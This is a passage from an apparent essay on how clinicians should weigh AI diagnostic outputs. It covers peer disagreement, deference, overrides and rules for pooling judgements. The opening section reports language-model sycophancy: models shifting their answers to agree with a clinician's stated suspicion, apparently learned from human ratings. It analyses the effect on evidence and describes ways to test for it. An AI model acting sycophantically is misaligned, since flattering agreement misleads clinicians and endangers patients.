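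Unlike a fixed classifier, a language model sometimes changes its answers to match what the user seems to believe, a tendency known as sycophancy. One likely cause is training on people's ratings, because people may prefer answers that agree with them.

Telling a language model which answer you suspect can make its agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose a model that gets no hint names a disease in 90% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. A clinician puts the probability of disease at 50%, and her errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model then names the disease, the probability rises to 90%. Now suppose she first mentions her suspicion, and the model switches to agreeing with her in half of the cases where it would have contradicted her, whether or not the patient has the disease. Its agreement now raises the probability to only about 63%.

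| | Model agrees: diseased | Model agrees: healthy | Probability after agreement | Probability after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gives no hint | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| She mentions her suspicion | 95% | 55% | 63% | 10% |

Once a clinician has shared her opinion with a language model, its agreement loses most of its value as evidence, because the model now agrees about more than half of the healthy patients too. Disagreement is rarer but as informative as before, provided the model switches to her view equally often whether its original answer was right or wrong. She should therefore take little reassurance from the model's agreement and pay attention when it disagrees.

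She might instead ask first and object afterwards. The model first answers that the patient doesn't have the disease, which lowers her estimate from 50% to 10%. She says she disagrees, and the model changes its answer. If the model is equally likely to abandon a right answer or a wrong one when challenged, the change is not evidence either way, and her estimate should stay at 10%. If it is three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, the change has a likelihood ratio of 3, and her estimate should rise to 25%, which is still below the original 50% because the first answer was stronger evidence than the retraction.

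The case is different if she gives the model new information, such as a blood result it didn't have. A good adviser should change its answer in response to evidence, so a model that never did would be defective too. But it should respond to the evidence, not to the user's insistence. Junior doctors also give way to consultants for bad reasons, but a language model is easier to test. The clinician can describe the same patient in several new conversations, sometimes with no opinion and sometimes with the opposite one, and see whether the answer follows the opinion she states. If it does, the model is mostly repeating her own opinion when it agrees with her. Developers change their models, so a hospital would have to repeat the tests after each update.

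### What depends on the classification

An image classifier is most like a diagnostic test, and a language model is more like an adviser whom nobody can hold to account. Neither should get the default trust that anti-reductionists extend to people. A nurse can't validate every system she uses, but if her hospital has tested a model and approved it for a purpose, she may rely on it for that purpose unless something seems wrong. She is trusting the hospital's procedures, much as Goldberg's later view allows for instruments, so her trust doesn't extend to a chatbot on her phone.

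A colleague who gives a careless opinion answers for it, but responsibility for a model's error is harder to assign because developers, hospital managers and clinicians all contributed to the decision. Freiman, following Helen Nissenbaum, calls this a problem of "many hands" and leaves its solution to future work. Sparrow and Flenady want a suitably qualified person to vouch for the model, with some way of checking that it works. They also warn against blaming people for outputs they had no means of assessing. A hospital does this if it makes clinicians answer for the model's accuracy but never shows them the validation results. It would be fairer for the people who approved the model to answer for its general reliability, and for clinicians to answer for how they used its output with each patient.

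The classification also affects what counts as a reason to discount an output. A colleague's opinion deserves less weight if he is tired, has a financial interest or wants to please. Fatigue doesn't affect a model, but a new scanner, a software update or an unfamiliar kind of patient may make its output less reliable. Commercial interests can influence how a company sets its model's probabilities, and a language model's answer may depend on how the user phrased the question.

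An absurd mistake also says less about a model's other outputs than about a person's other judgements. If a radiologist diagnosed a tumour in a photograph of a cat, her colleagues would doubt everything else she had reported that day. The same mistake by an image classifier, as noted earlier, is no reason to stop using it on scans. Conversely, a person who discusses a disease fluently has usually studied it, but a language model can write just as fluently about a disease that doesn't exist.

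## When the person and the model disagree

A clinician reads a scan as clear, but a model with about the same accuracy flags it. Philosophers have long studied the human version of this problem, in which two people with the same evidence and similar abilities, called epistemic peers, reach different conclusions.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that the usual definitions of a peer require equality in such things as intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and familiarity with the evidence. Elga uses a simpler test, under which someone is your peer about a claim if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, warn that notions such as intelligence and freedom from bias hardly apply to AI systems. Elga's test avoids this difficulty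 because it depends only on how likely each party is to be wrong.

### Equal weight and its rivals

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One does the sum in her head and gets $43 each, and another gets $45. They have done this many times, and the two have been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is unusually tired tonight or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks each should be roughly as confident in $45 as in $43.

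Christensen also imagines two doctors who have studied the same patient and discussed the case thoroughly. The first puts the probability of theory A at 65%, and the second at 35%. If theory A is true, the treatment most likely to save the patient is excruciating. Christensen argues that the first doctor can't prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's estimate just as well as her own.

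Elga defends this equal weight view with a horse race. Two friends who think they are equally good judges watch the finish, and one is confident that horse A won and the other that horse B did. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right. She would then have some evidence that she is the better judge, and over 100 such disagreements she would expect to have been right about 70 times. She could become almost certain that she was the better judge without learning the result of a single race, which is absurd. A hospital makes the same mistake if it scores a model's flags by whether the radiologist accepted them, because this method counts the radiologist as right every time.

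The view relies on a principle that Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls Independence. When a person decides how much weight another's opinion deserves, she should not rely on the reasoning behind her own opinion on the same question. Otherwise she could dismiss anyone who disagrees by reasoning that her answer is true, so they must be mistaken, and even a novice could dismiss a whole field of experts this way.

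Thomas Kelly has defended two alternatives. In *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), he took a steadfast position, on which a person who has examined the evidence thoroughly doesn't have to change her mind merely because a peer strongly disagrees. He held that what it is reasonable to believe usually depends on who judged the evidence correctly. *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (2010) gives the peer's verdict a larger role. On this total evidence view, the verdict is one reason to weigh with all the others, including the evidence both people started with.

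In Kelly's main objection to equal weight, two people called Right and Wrong have evidence that supports a probability of 20% for some claim. Right says 20%, Wrong says 80%, and equal weight seems to require both to move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that both must move equally far when only one made a mistake. In a second case, the evidence again supports 20%, but one person says 70% and the other 90%. If they settle on 80%, they seem to have turned two bad judgements into a reasonable one just by comparing them.

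Christensen replies that equal weight is the right response to one piece of evidence, the peer's disagreement, and does not excuse earlier mistakes. Wrong's 50% is still a flawed belief because he misread the original evidence and should have moved further. Right's 50% is roughly rational because she responded properly to evidence that happened to mislead her.

Christensen also denies that giving a peer equal weight always means splitting the difference. If someone is 92% confident of something and learns that a peer is 91% confident, she should probably become more confident, because the peer has checked her work. The effect can be much larger for the clinician and the model. Taken by itself, a flag from the clinician means a 47% probability of disease, and a flag from the model means 50%. When both flag a patient, averaging gives about 48%, but the correct probability is 89% if their errors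 are unrelated.

Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes the equal weight view, so anyone who does believe it would have to become less confident in it. This is awkward for a general theory of disagreement, but it matters less for scans, where people can count how often each party was right.

### An argument for moving towards the model

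Applied to the clinician, the case for equal weight runs as follows:

1. If two parties are equally likely to be mistaken when they disagree, neither should favour her own verdict because it is hers.
2. In judging how likely the other party is to be mistaken, a person should not rely on the reasoning that led to her own verdict.
3. Setting that reasoning aside, the clinician and the model are about equally likely to be mistaken when they disagree.
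4. So a clinician who disagrees with the model should move her estimate towards the model's.

Elga's horse race example supports the rule against favouring one's own verdict. A steadfast clinician could reply that she may keep her confidence if she has read the scan correctly. That could be true as an account of rationality, but she can't act on it, because a clinician who has overlooked a tumour feels just as sure that she read the scan correctly. A hospital therefore can't usefully tell its staff to stand firm only when they are right.

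Independence is less restrictive than it first appears. Elga allows a person to take account of the circumstances of a disagreement, as long as she can do so without working through the disputed question again. If her friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day is hot, she may favour her own answer. A clinician may likewise give the model less weight because the scan came from the portable scanner and the model does badly on those scans. She may also take into account that she has evidence the model lacks. In one of Christensen's examples, a friend suspects that Christensen had cereal for breakfast, but he vividly remembers bacon and eggs. He needn't change his mind, because the obvious explanation is that his friend didn't see his breakfast.

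An absurd answer can count as a circumstance too. In a version of the restaurant example with a smaller bill, one diner gets $28 and her friend says $280. Elga would let her keep her answer, because the diner would have expected beforehand that an answer that struck her as insane would be wrong. This reasoning is harder to apply to models, which do make absurd mistakes but may also detect patterns that people can't see. A correct flag based on such a pattern could look absurd to a radiologist.

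The claim that the two are about equally likely to be mistaken is one that a hospital can check. Suppose their errors are unrelated. Among the 1,000 patients described earlier, the clinician and the model disagree about 188:

| Who flags the patient | Number of patients | Clinician is right | Model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 99 | 81 (82%) | 18 (18%) |
| Clinician only | 89 | 8 (9%) | 81 (91%) |
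| All disagreements | 188 | 89 (47%) | 99 (53%) |

When the clinician and the model disagree, how often she is right depends on which of them flags disease. She is right 82% of the time when only the model does, but 9% of the time when only she does, because most of the patients are healthy and so whoever says "no disease" is usually right. Over all their disagreements she is right 47% of the time, which makes them nearly peers by Elga's test, but that figure is far from her accuracy in either kind of disagreement.

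The base rate also affects whether the two are peers. If half of the patients had the disease, the clinician would be right in only 39% of disagreements, although neither reader had become better or worse. She would be right 33% of the time when only the model flagged a patient, and 47% when only she did.

In Elga's full statement of the view, a person's confidence that she is right should match how likely she would have thought this beforehand, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Those circumstances can include whether the clinician or the model raised the flag, because she can take that into account without relying on anything she saw in the scan. So even if she and the model are peers overall, that doesn't settle what she should believe about a particular patient.

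The argument's conclusion still holds, but a person can move towards the model's prediction without deferring to it. Of the patients the clinician clears, 2.4% have the disease. If the model flags one of them, she should raise her estimate to 18% but still think that the patient is probably healthy. If she flags a patient and the model doesn't, she should lower her estimate from 47% to 9% and conclude that she was probably wrong.

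### Can a model be a peer if it gives no reasons?

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, deny that a doctor can have a peer disagreement with an AI system. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one convinces the other or they realise they need more evidence. The diagnostic systems Kempt and Nagel have in mind neither offer reasons in this sense nor respond to the doctor's. Tools that show which features influenced an output don't make such an exchange possible, because the doctor has to use her own assumptions to interpret what they show. If she could adjust the system's settings until its answer seemed sensible, the system would no longer be a check on her judgement.

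This is a good reason to value colleagues, but it doesn't show that a model's prediction should carry less weight. The friends at the restaurant compare only their totals, not how they reached them, and the friends at the race just name a horse. The other's record gives each friend reason to reconsider before any discussion begins. Exchanging reasons then gives them a way to find the mistake. The clinician can't do this with the model, but can partly make up for it by looking again at the area the model highlighted or by ordering another test.

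Kempt and Nagel also object that a track record is a global argument and doesn't apply to a specific disagreement. The table partly answers this, since a hospital can break the record down by who raised the flag, and by scanner or type of patient. But it can't break the record down to a single patient, whereas a colleague may be able to point to the shadow the clinician missed.

Pozzi and colleagues discuss a 2020 paper by Grote and Berens that is more favourable to the model. In their example, a dermatologist diagnoses one skin disease and an algorithm diagnoses another with similar confidence. Grote and Berens think it is hard for her to know how much weight to give the output when she can't see how the algorithm reached it. But they suggest that deferring would seem reasonable, because experts' opinions probably went into training and validating the algorithm. That does give a novice more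 reason to worry when it disagrees with her. But the algorithm may also have learned the experts' shared mistakes, and its output is one imperfect estimate of what they would have said, not several new opinions. The similar confidence also means little unless the dermatologist and the algorithm are both well calibrated.

### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel focus mainly on responsibility. They hold that when a second opinion contradicts the doctor in charge, she takes on a burden of proof and can't dismiss it without justification. But she can't argue with a machine's second opinion or explain why it is wrong. They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", which requires another doctor's opinion if an AI system contradicts the first doctor's initial diagnosis, and nothing more if it agrees.

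Kempt and Nagel defend the rule with an analogy. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. He disagrees with her diagnosis, then dies in an accident before they can discuss it. They say that we would not allow her simply to adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. Perhaps so, but his death doesn't make him less likely to have been right. She would be foolish to ignore his opinion, and could reasonably order a test because of it. The analogy supports the claim that a living doctor must answer for the decision, but it doesn't settle how much her colleague's disagreement should change her confidence in her diagnosis.

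The rule assumes that the doctor judges first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a short article about their proposal, Kempt and Nagel worry that doctors might consult the system first and then work backwards to a diagnosis that fits. They suggest software that only reacts to a diagnosis the doctor has already made.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying too. Two judges can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong, so a doctor who treats the model's output as confirmation must be able to say why it confirms anything. They infer that a rule requiring another doctor's opinion after a disagreement would have to require one after every agreement too, which would use up the time that AI is supposed to save. Pozzi and colleagues add that when a doctor makes the same mistake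 as the system, she may become more confident in it and stop investigating. They call this "false confirmation", a term from Rosenbacke and colleagues.

The seriousness of the problem depends on what the clinician and the model agree about and how much their errors overlap. If their errors are unrelated, the rule sends the 188 disputed patients to another doctor, and only 11 of the 812 agreed verdicts are wrong. In the earlier example of shared errors, only 108 patients go to another doctor, but more than a third of the patients whom both flag are healthy, and the rule requires no further opinion on any patient both flag. It does require one when only the clinician flags a patient, although the patient is healthy in 92% of those cases. Whether the two verdicts match is therefore a poor guide to which patients most need another look.

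Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement between a clinician and a model needs to be justified, but a hospital can sometimes do this by comparing its clinicians' errors with the model's instead of asking another doctor. Such a comparison could justify accepting a joint "no disease", which is wrong for fewer than 1% of patients in both examples. If the clinician and the model tended to make the same errors, the hospital would find it much harder to justify dangerous treatment just because both had flagged disease. Another doctor may not help much in that case. She looks at the same scan and has had similar training, so she may repeat the first clinician's mistake, and only data can show how well she breaks ties.

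A clinician also needs a justification for overriding the model. Pozzi and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to disregard or reverse an output, but they find that such rules don't specify when to do so. They illustrate the danger of unjustified overrides with a 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, in which five people were seriously injured because a person overruled a computerised safety system.

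Hospitals that ask clinicians to explain their decisions should ask both when they follow the model and when they override it. Requiring an explanation only for overrides makes following the model the easy option, even when it is wrong, while requiring one only for agreement gives clinicians an incentive to ignore it. In either case, the clinician should explain why the verdict she accepted is credible for this patient.

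### Disagreeing about facts and about what to do

The clinician and the model can disagree about whether a patient is ill and still agree on what to do next. Suppose a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. When only the model flags a patient, the probability is 18%. The clinician is probably right that the patient is healthy, but she should still order the biopsy. If she decided by who was more likely to be right, she would wrongly skip it. When only she flags the patient, the probability is 9%, which is just too low to justify a biopsy.

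People can also agree about the facts and disagree about treatment. Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old patient with a small pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A hypothetical AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clotting but make bleeding more likely. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs. Clinical guidelines don't settle the matter, because such small clots may not always need treatment.

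Pozzi and colleagues argue that the right response depends on the source of the disagreement:

- **Evidence.** Dr Parker has seen that the patient is stable, while PE-TER may have relied mainly on the scan.
- **Weight.** Both may know about the earlier bleeding but differ about how much it matters.
- **Risk and values.** Both may want to avoid danger, with PE-TER's recommendation guarding against the clot and Dr Parker's against a haemorrhage.

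Disagreements about values need to be handled separately from disagreements about facts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Dr Parker and PE-TER both estimate that giving anticoagulants to 100 such patients would prevent two dangerous clots and cause three major bleeds. If a clot is twice as harmful as a bleed, the drugs prevent four units of harm and cause three, so they are worth giving. If clots and bleeds are equally harmful, the drugs prevent two units and cause three, so monitoring is better. We can't choose between these recommendations by checking who has been right more often, because neither involves a factual mistake. We can choose by considering the patient's priorities, and this patient is worried about bleeding after bad experiences with anticoagulants.

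When the software gives only a recommendation, it is hard to tell which kind of disagreement has occurred. "Full dose" could reflect a high estimate of the danger from the clot, a low estimate of the risk of bleeding, or a judgement that clots are much worse than bleeds. If the software gave separate estimates of the two risks, Dr Parker could compare them with her own and discuss the choice with the patient.

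The rule of disagreement works badly in this case because treatment for an embolism has to be prompt and, as Pozzi and colleagues point out, another doctor might recommend yet another treatment. They suggest that Dr Parker could instead reconsider and choose a short course of anticoagulants. They argue that disagreement can be useful because it makes people more cautious and leads them to look for more evidence. That seems right, but a compromise between two treatments is not necessarily safer than either. A short course might expose the patient to some risk of bleeding without preventing the clot from growing, so it needs its own supporting evidence.

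Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not have one standard protocol for every kind of disagreement. A default can still work for a narrow task that staff repeat many times. A hospital that knows how often the model is right when it alone flags a patient could order further imaging for every such patient. It couldn't write a similar default for Dr Parker's patient, because the decision depends partly on how much that patient fears another bleed.

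## When to defer and when to override

Choosing a default is easier when the model is clearly better than the person. Suppose a junior doctor and a model independently read the scans of the same 1,000 patients, and she is right about 800 while the model is right about 900. They disagree about 220 patients, of whom the model is right about 160 and she is right about 60. She can't treat the model as equally reliable, and would do better to always follow it than to always trust herself. But if she could tell which 60 she was right about, she could override the model for those patients alone and reach 96% accuracy.

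*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) takes up Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority. Roughly, an authority is someone who is much better placed than you to find the truth about a subject, who can help you find it, and whom you correctly recognise as such. Authority in this sense is relative to the person who might defer. A grandmother can be an authority for her young grandson on how fish breathe without knowing much zoology, and a model can be one for a junior doctor but not for the best radiologist in the hospital.

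### Replacing one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace your other reasons for and against a claim, rather than just being added to them. This idea, called preemption, is adapted from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who applied it to authorities that tell people what to do. If the junior doctor treats the model this way and it flags a scan that looked clear to her, then on this view it would be irrational for her to weigh her own impression against the model's result.

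The main case for preemption is the track-record argument:

1. Over some range of cases, the authority makes fewer mistakes than you do.
2. If you adopt its verdict every time, you will make only the mistakes that it makes.
3. If you sometimes keep your own verdict against the authority's, you will be wrong more often than it is in those cases.
4. So you will make the fewest mistakes by adopting its verdict every time.

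A hospital can check the first premise, and the second is plainly true. The third doesn't follow from the first. The junior doctor is wrong in most of her disagreements with the model, but she doesn't have to override it in all of them. If she overrode it for only 60 of the 220 patients and was right about 36 of those, she would be more accurate than the model.

Jennifer Lackey has suggested deferring to an authority unless you are sure it is wrong. Hexsel replies in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* that laypeople are often certain of false things, and that their certainty often comes from knowing little about the subject. Whether Lackey's policy is a good one probably depends on who feels sure. It might have suited the experienced dermatologists in Tschandl's experiment, but probably not the less experienced ones, who deferred more readily and gained more from the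 model.

The philosopher Bokros defends the third premise differently, arguing that a source isn't an authority for you on the cases where you can reliably tell that it's wrong. This saves the premise, but only by making it close to true by definition. The junior doctor would then have to work out which patients the model is an authority on, which is no easier than working out when to override it.

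In a well-known objection to preemption, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour, and preemption seems to require her to believe him. Zagzebski answers that the patient can be more confident that nobody should take so many pills than that this doctor is a good guide to her health. In Bokros's version, she might be 99% sure that he knows better than she does on any medical matter, but 99.9999% sure that she shouldn't take the pills. She should therefore stop treating him as an authority on this point. That is sensible advice, but to follow it she has to use her own opinion about the pills, which preemption was supposed to set aside.

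### Weighing the verdict with everything else

The main rival to preemption is the total evidence view, extended from peers to authorities. On this view, an authority's verdict may be a very weighty reason, but it doesn't replace the others. Lackey, who defends the view, worries that preemption leaves people open to predatory experts, such as a doctor who assures a patient that an assault is standard medical practice. Hexsel thinks preemption can handle such cases, because the patient has good reason to doubt that the doctor believes what he is telling her. Jäger, another defender, values understanding as well as true belief, and worries that someone who only copies verdicts may understand very little.

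Katherine Dormandy objects that preemption discards good reasons even when they agree with the authority. Suppose a hiker has some evidence that certain flowers are gentians, and a botanist then tells him that they are. If she later turns out to have faked her credentials, his own evidence still supports the belief. Arnon Keren had earlier raised the difficulty that the authority has probably already considered such evidence, so a person who adds it to her verdict counts it twice.

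If the junior doctor and the model responded to the same shadow, her reading may add almost nothing to the model's flag. But if the hospital later discovers that a software fault corrupted the flag, her reading is the only evidence left, which is another reason to record it separately.

Bokros, whom Lange cites in support of total evidence views, turns the dispute into a question about probabilities and asks which policy would make them most accurate. Full preemption means adopting the authority's probability as your own. Bokros argues that this is right only if you are certain that the authority is better placed than you are. Otherwise you should take a weighted average:

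new probability = *c* × authority's probability + (1 − *c*) × your own probability

Here *c* is how confident you are that the authority is better placed. If the model puts the probability of disease at 90% and the junior doctor puts it at 20%, she should move to 86.5% if she is 95% confident that the model is better placed, and to 69% if she is only 70% confident. Preemption is the special case where *c* is 100%. The total evidence view is right about nearly every real case, but by itself it doesn't settle how much weight to give the authority. Bokros expects laypeople's own opinions to make very little difference when they deal with genuine experts.

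This average assumes that the person has no evidence that the authority lacks. If she does have such evidence, Bokros accepts Elga's proposal that she adopt the probability the authority would give if it had her evidence too. The junior doctor can sometimes find this probability by entering a new blood result and running the model again. If the model reads only images, she can't enter the result and would have to estimate its effect herself, which she may do badly. Bokros gives the example of an amateur detective who finds a clue that the police missed. He thinks it points to one suspect, but someone who knew the whole case might see that it points to another.

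### Can a model be an authority?

Rico Hauswald has examined whether there could be artificial epistemic authorities, and Lange thinks some AI systems may qualify because they give reliable advice, are more accurate than people at certain narrow tasks, and are relied on by users much as experts are by laypeople. Some definitions would exclude these systems by requiring an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Lange counts this against the definitions, because it seems obvious to Lange that AI systems already serve as authorities, though critics of the idea are unlikely to accept that.

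*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) uses virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through a person's intellectual abilities, to argue that AI systems can't have genuine expertise. It opposes the idea that high accuracy obliges people to rely on a system's predictions. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) answers Hauswald by arguing that language models can't be authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* makes the more practical objection that revising philosophical concepts to fit AI does little to help answer the important questions.

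That complaint seems right in the junior doctor's case. The critics may be correct that the model lacks expertise and can't be held accountable for its mistakes, but it would still be right about 900 patients, compared with her 800. The track-record argument depends only on those numbers, so it has the same weaknesses whether or not the model counts as an authority.

### Lange's case against preemption for machines

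Lange thinks three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine. The first is that an authority may have overlooked something a non-expert knows. People who have seen an opaque system succeed many times may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. This is a real danger with a language model that has been given a patient's whole record, but a smaller one with a model that is given only scans, because the doctor knows it didn't have the blood results. She can seldom be so sure what a colleague has considered.

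The second objection is that preemption can trap people in communities that trust bad authorities. Lange argues that AI systems can shape what users see and believe without the users noticing, and that these systems don't show the hesitation or faulty reasoning that might expose a bad human authority. The argument applies better to a chatbot or a news feed than to a hospital's image classifier, whose mistakes biopsies reveal. A well-calibrated classifier also shows something like hesitation by giving middling probabilities for difficult scans, although it may still give high probabilities to wrong answers on unfamiliar ones.

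Third, preemption asks people to give up their own reasons, and a model that provides only a verdict doesn't replace them. This may not make a doctor's beliefs less accurate, but it limits what she can tell her patients. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) argues that patients trust a doctor's authority because she can and must give reasons for her judgement, even though many of them never ask. Statistics describe the average patient, so she has to explain how she applied them to this one. If she has simply adopted an unexplained output, she can only cite the model's track record. Funer accepts that accuracy is often enough, but thinks that some medical decisions, and perhaps most, require more.

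Lange therefore proposes that the user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

1. The case lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers.

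If the hospital validated its model only on the main scanner, a portable scan meets the first condition. Repeated false flags on patients with implants would meet the second. The junior doctor's disagreement doesn't meet the third, because she is less reliable than the model, but a senior radiologist's would. A senior radiologist could disagree with the model often. The clinician in the earlier example, who was nearly as accurate as the model, would disagree with it on 188 of 1,000 patients if their errors were unrelated.

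The junior doctor can use these conditions to decide when to stop deferring, but not what to believe instead. She may have good reason to distrust a flag on a portable scan, but her own reading of the same poor image could be even less reliable, so she might need a better scan before she decides either way.

### Is this preemption with exceptions?

Lange's rule closely resembles a version of preemption that Constantin and Grundmann proposed and that Hexsel defends in a narrower form, for laypeople facing experts. On this version, a layperson may use her own evidence from within the expert's field only if she has reason to believe that the expert ignored it, which is almost the same as Lange's fourth condition. She may always use evidence from outside the field.

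A defender of preemption could also accept the other three conditions. A source is no longer an authority on a question that falls outside its field or on which it keeps making the same error, and when two authorities disagree, nobody can adopt both verdicts.

The two views could still differ when none of the conditions applies. Suppose the model gives an 87% probability of disease and the junior doctor, looking at the same scan, has a slight doubt. Under preemption she should believe 87%. Lange defines the output as a reason to be combined with her own, so her doubt should lower her estimate, perhaps to 84%. But Lange's rule is about whether to believe that the patient has the disease, and under that rule she should defer, so both views give the same answer to that question. The three-point difference would matter only if the threshold for treatment fell between 84% and 87%.

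Lange claims that the total evidence view preserves people's skills, gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on morality, and explains why distrust of some systems is reasonable. But preemption with exceptions has much the same advantages, because anyone who allows exceptions has to watch for them. As Lange states the rule, the two views differ little.

Still, there is a good reason to prefer the total evidence view for trained users. An estimate that combines a user's judgement with an authority's can be more accurate than the authority's alone, even if the user's own is much worse. Hexsel argues that a layperson who gives her own evidence any weight will move away from a probability that she has reason to think is more accurate than hers, but that does not make the combined estimate less accurate than the authority's. At a base rate of 10%, the model's flag meant a 50% probability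 of disease. A poor reader might catch only 60% of diseased patients and clear only 70% of healthy ones. If her errors are unrelated to the model's and she clears a patient whom it flagged, the probability falls to 36%.

Preemption would discard that information. The loss matters little when the user is a patient who can't read scans at all, which is close to the case Hexsel has in mind, but it can matter a lot when the user is a doctor.

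### Broken legs

People can easily persuade themselves that they have information the model leaves out. In the original broken-leg case, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. We then learn that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, and no sensible person would stick to its prediction.

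The example is persuasive because a broken leg is such strong evidence. The odds that the professor will go to the cinema are 9 to 1, so a new fact makes staying at home the better bet only if it is more than nine times as probable when he stays as when he goes. A broken leg easily meets that standard. Suppose instead that he looked tired this afternoon, and that he is twice as likely to look tired on days when he stays in. The probability that he will go falls only to 82%, so we should still expect him to go. The formula doesn't account for tiredness either, which is a reason to adjust its prediction slightly, but someone who overrides it because he looked tired will usually be wrong.

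Much of the early evidence about overrides comes from research comparing clinical prediction, in which a person combines the information using her own judgement, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines it. Meehl reviewed about 20 of these comparisons in 1954. By later counts, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, or all but one. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula saw so many exceptions that they made more wrong changes than right ones.

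Some psychologists rejected the whole approach. Gordon Allport had argued in the 1940s that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. He was right, since the same boy belongs to other groups with different rates. But a clinician who disregards the 80% figure needs better evidence about the boy, and the comparisons suggested that clinical impressions seldom provided it.

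Those findings are old, and they concern simple formulas, not networks that read images. Later reviews of many more comparisons still found that statistical methods usually matched or beat clinicians, though often by a small margin. More recently, the emergency physicians studied by Alur and colleagues and the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had knowledge that the models lacked, but the radiologists often combined it badly with the AI's predictions. Experts may therefore have good reasons to make exceptions but still make them for the wrong patients.

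### Counting overrides

A person can find out whether her overrides help by keeping track of how they turn out. Suppose the junior doctor overrides the model for 60 of the 1,000 patients. Each verdict is either "disease" or "no disease", so every override either corrects an error or replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

| Overrides that correct an error | Overrides that spoil a right answer | Final accuracy |
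|---|---|---|
| 16 | 44 | 87.2% |
| 24 | 36 | 88.8% |
| 30 | 30 | 90.0% |
| 36 | 24 | 91.2% |

She breaks even when half of her overrides are right. The first row shows roughly what she could expect if she chose 60 of her 220 disagreements at random, because she is right in only 27% of them. To improve on the model, she has to find a group of patients for whom it is wrong more than half the time, which is more than five times its usual error rate of one in ten. If the model were 99% accurate, she would need a group for whom it was wrong more than 50 times as often as usual.

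A 50% threshold is right only if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, a clinician should dismiss a flag only when she is more than 90% likely to be right, and she should override a clearance whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. Accuracy can hide this difference because it counts both mistakes equally. The nearly equal clinician from the earlier example is right about 81 of the 99 patients whom only the model flags. If she dismissed all 99 flags, accuracy would rise from 90% to 96.3%, but 18 more diseased patients would go untreated, and the net benefit would fall from 80 units per 1,000 patients to 71.

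Even a good record can be too short to show that a doctor's overrides help. If 36 of 60 overrides are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 47% to 71%, so the junior doctor may still be doing harm. At the same success rate, she would need about 100 overrides to rule that out. The hospital could pool several doctors' records, but good results from a few doctors might then hide bad results from others.

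Recording the reason for each override makes the count more useful. Suppose in 20 of the 60 cases she knew a specific fact the model lacked, and was right 18 times. In the other 40 she read the same scan differently, and was also right 18 times. Together these are the 36 correct overrides that raised accuracy to 91.2%. If she had overridden the model only in the first 20 cases, accuracy would have been 91.6%, because she was wrong in 22 of the other 40.

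She also has to learn how the overrides turned out. Because missed disease is discovered later than false alarms, her early record will make her decisions to dismiss flags look better than they are. The hospital could correct for this by ordering further imaging for a random sample of the patients whose flags she dismissed. Until her record covers both dismissed flags and overruled clearances, she should overrule a model that is clearly better on such patients only when she can name a fact it lacked that is strong enough to reverse its prediction.

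## Rules for combining the two judgements

A hospital can record a doctor's judgement and a model's output separately and combine them with a fixed rule, instead of leaving the doctor to weigh them. The simplest rules need almost no data, but the ones that work best need records of past patients that include both judgements and the true diagnosis.

### Averaging and multiplying

The most familiar rule is a weighted average, which statisticians call a linear opinion pool:

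combined probability = *w* × model's probability + (1 − *w*) × clinician's probability

The hospital only has to choose the weight *w*, which it could base on the two track records. Bokros's rule for deferring to an authority has the same form.

Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. A clinician and a model each put one patient's probability at 70%, and their errors are unrelated. Any weighted average of the two is 70%. But each judgement has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of disease, so together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 49:9, a probability of about 84%. Averaging treats the second judgement as a repetition of the first, which is right if both rely only on the same shadow on a scan, but wrong if the second adds new evidence.

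Averaging can cause a larger error when the disease is less common. Suppose the base rate is 10% and two independent judgements of a patient's probability of disease are both 30%. Together they raise the probability to 62%, but their average is only 30%.

Geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, works on the odds:

combined odds = (model's odds)^*w* × (clinician's odds)^(1 − *w*)

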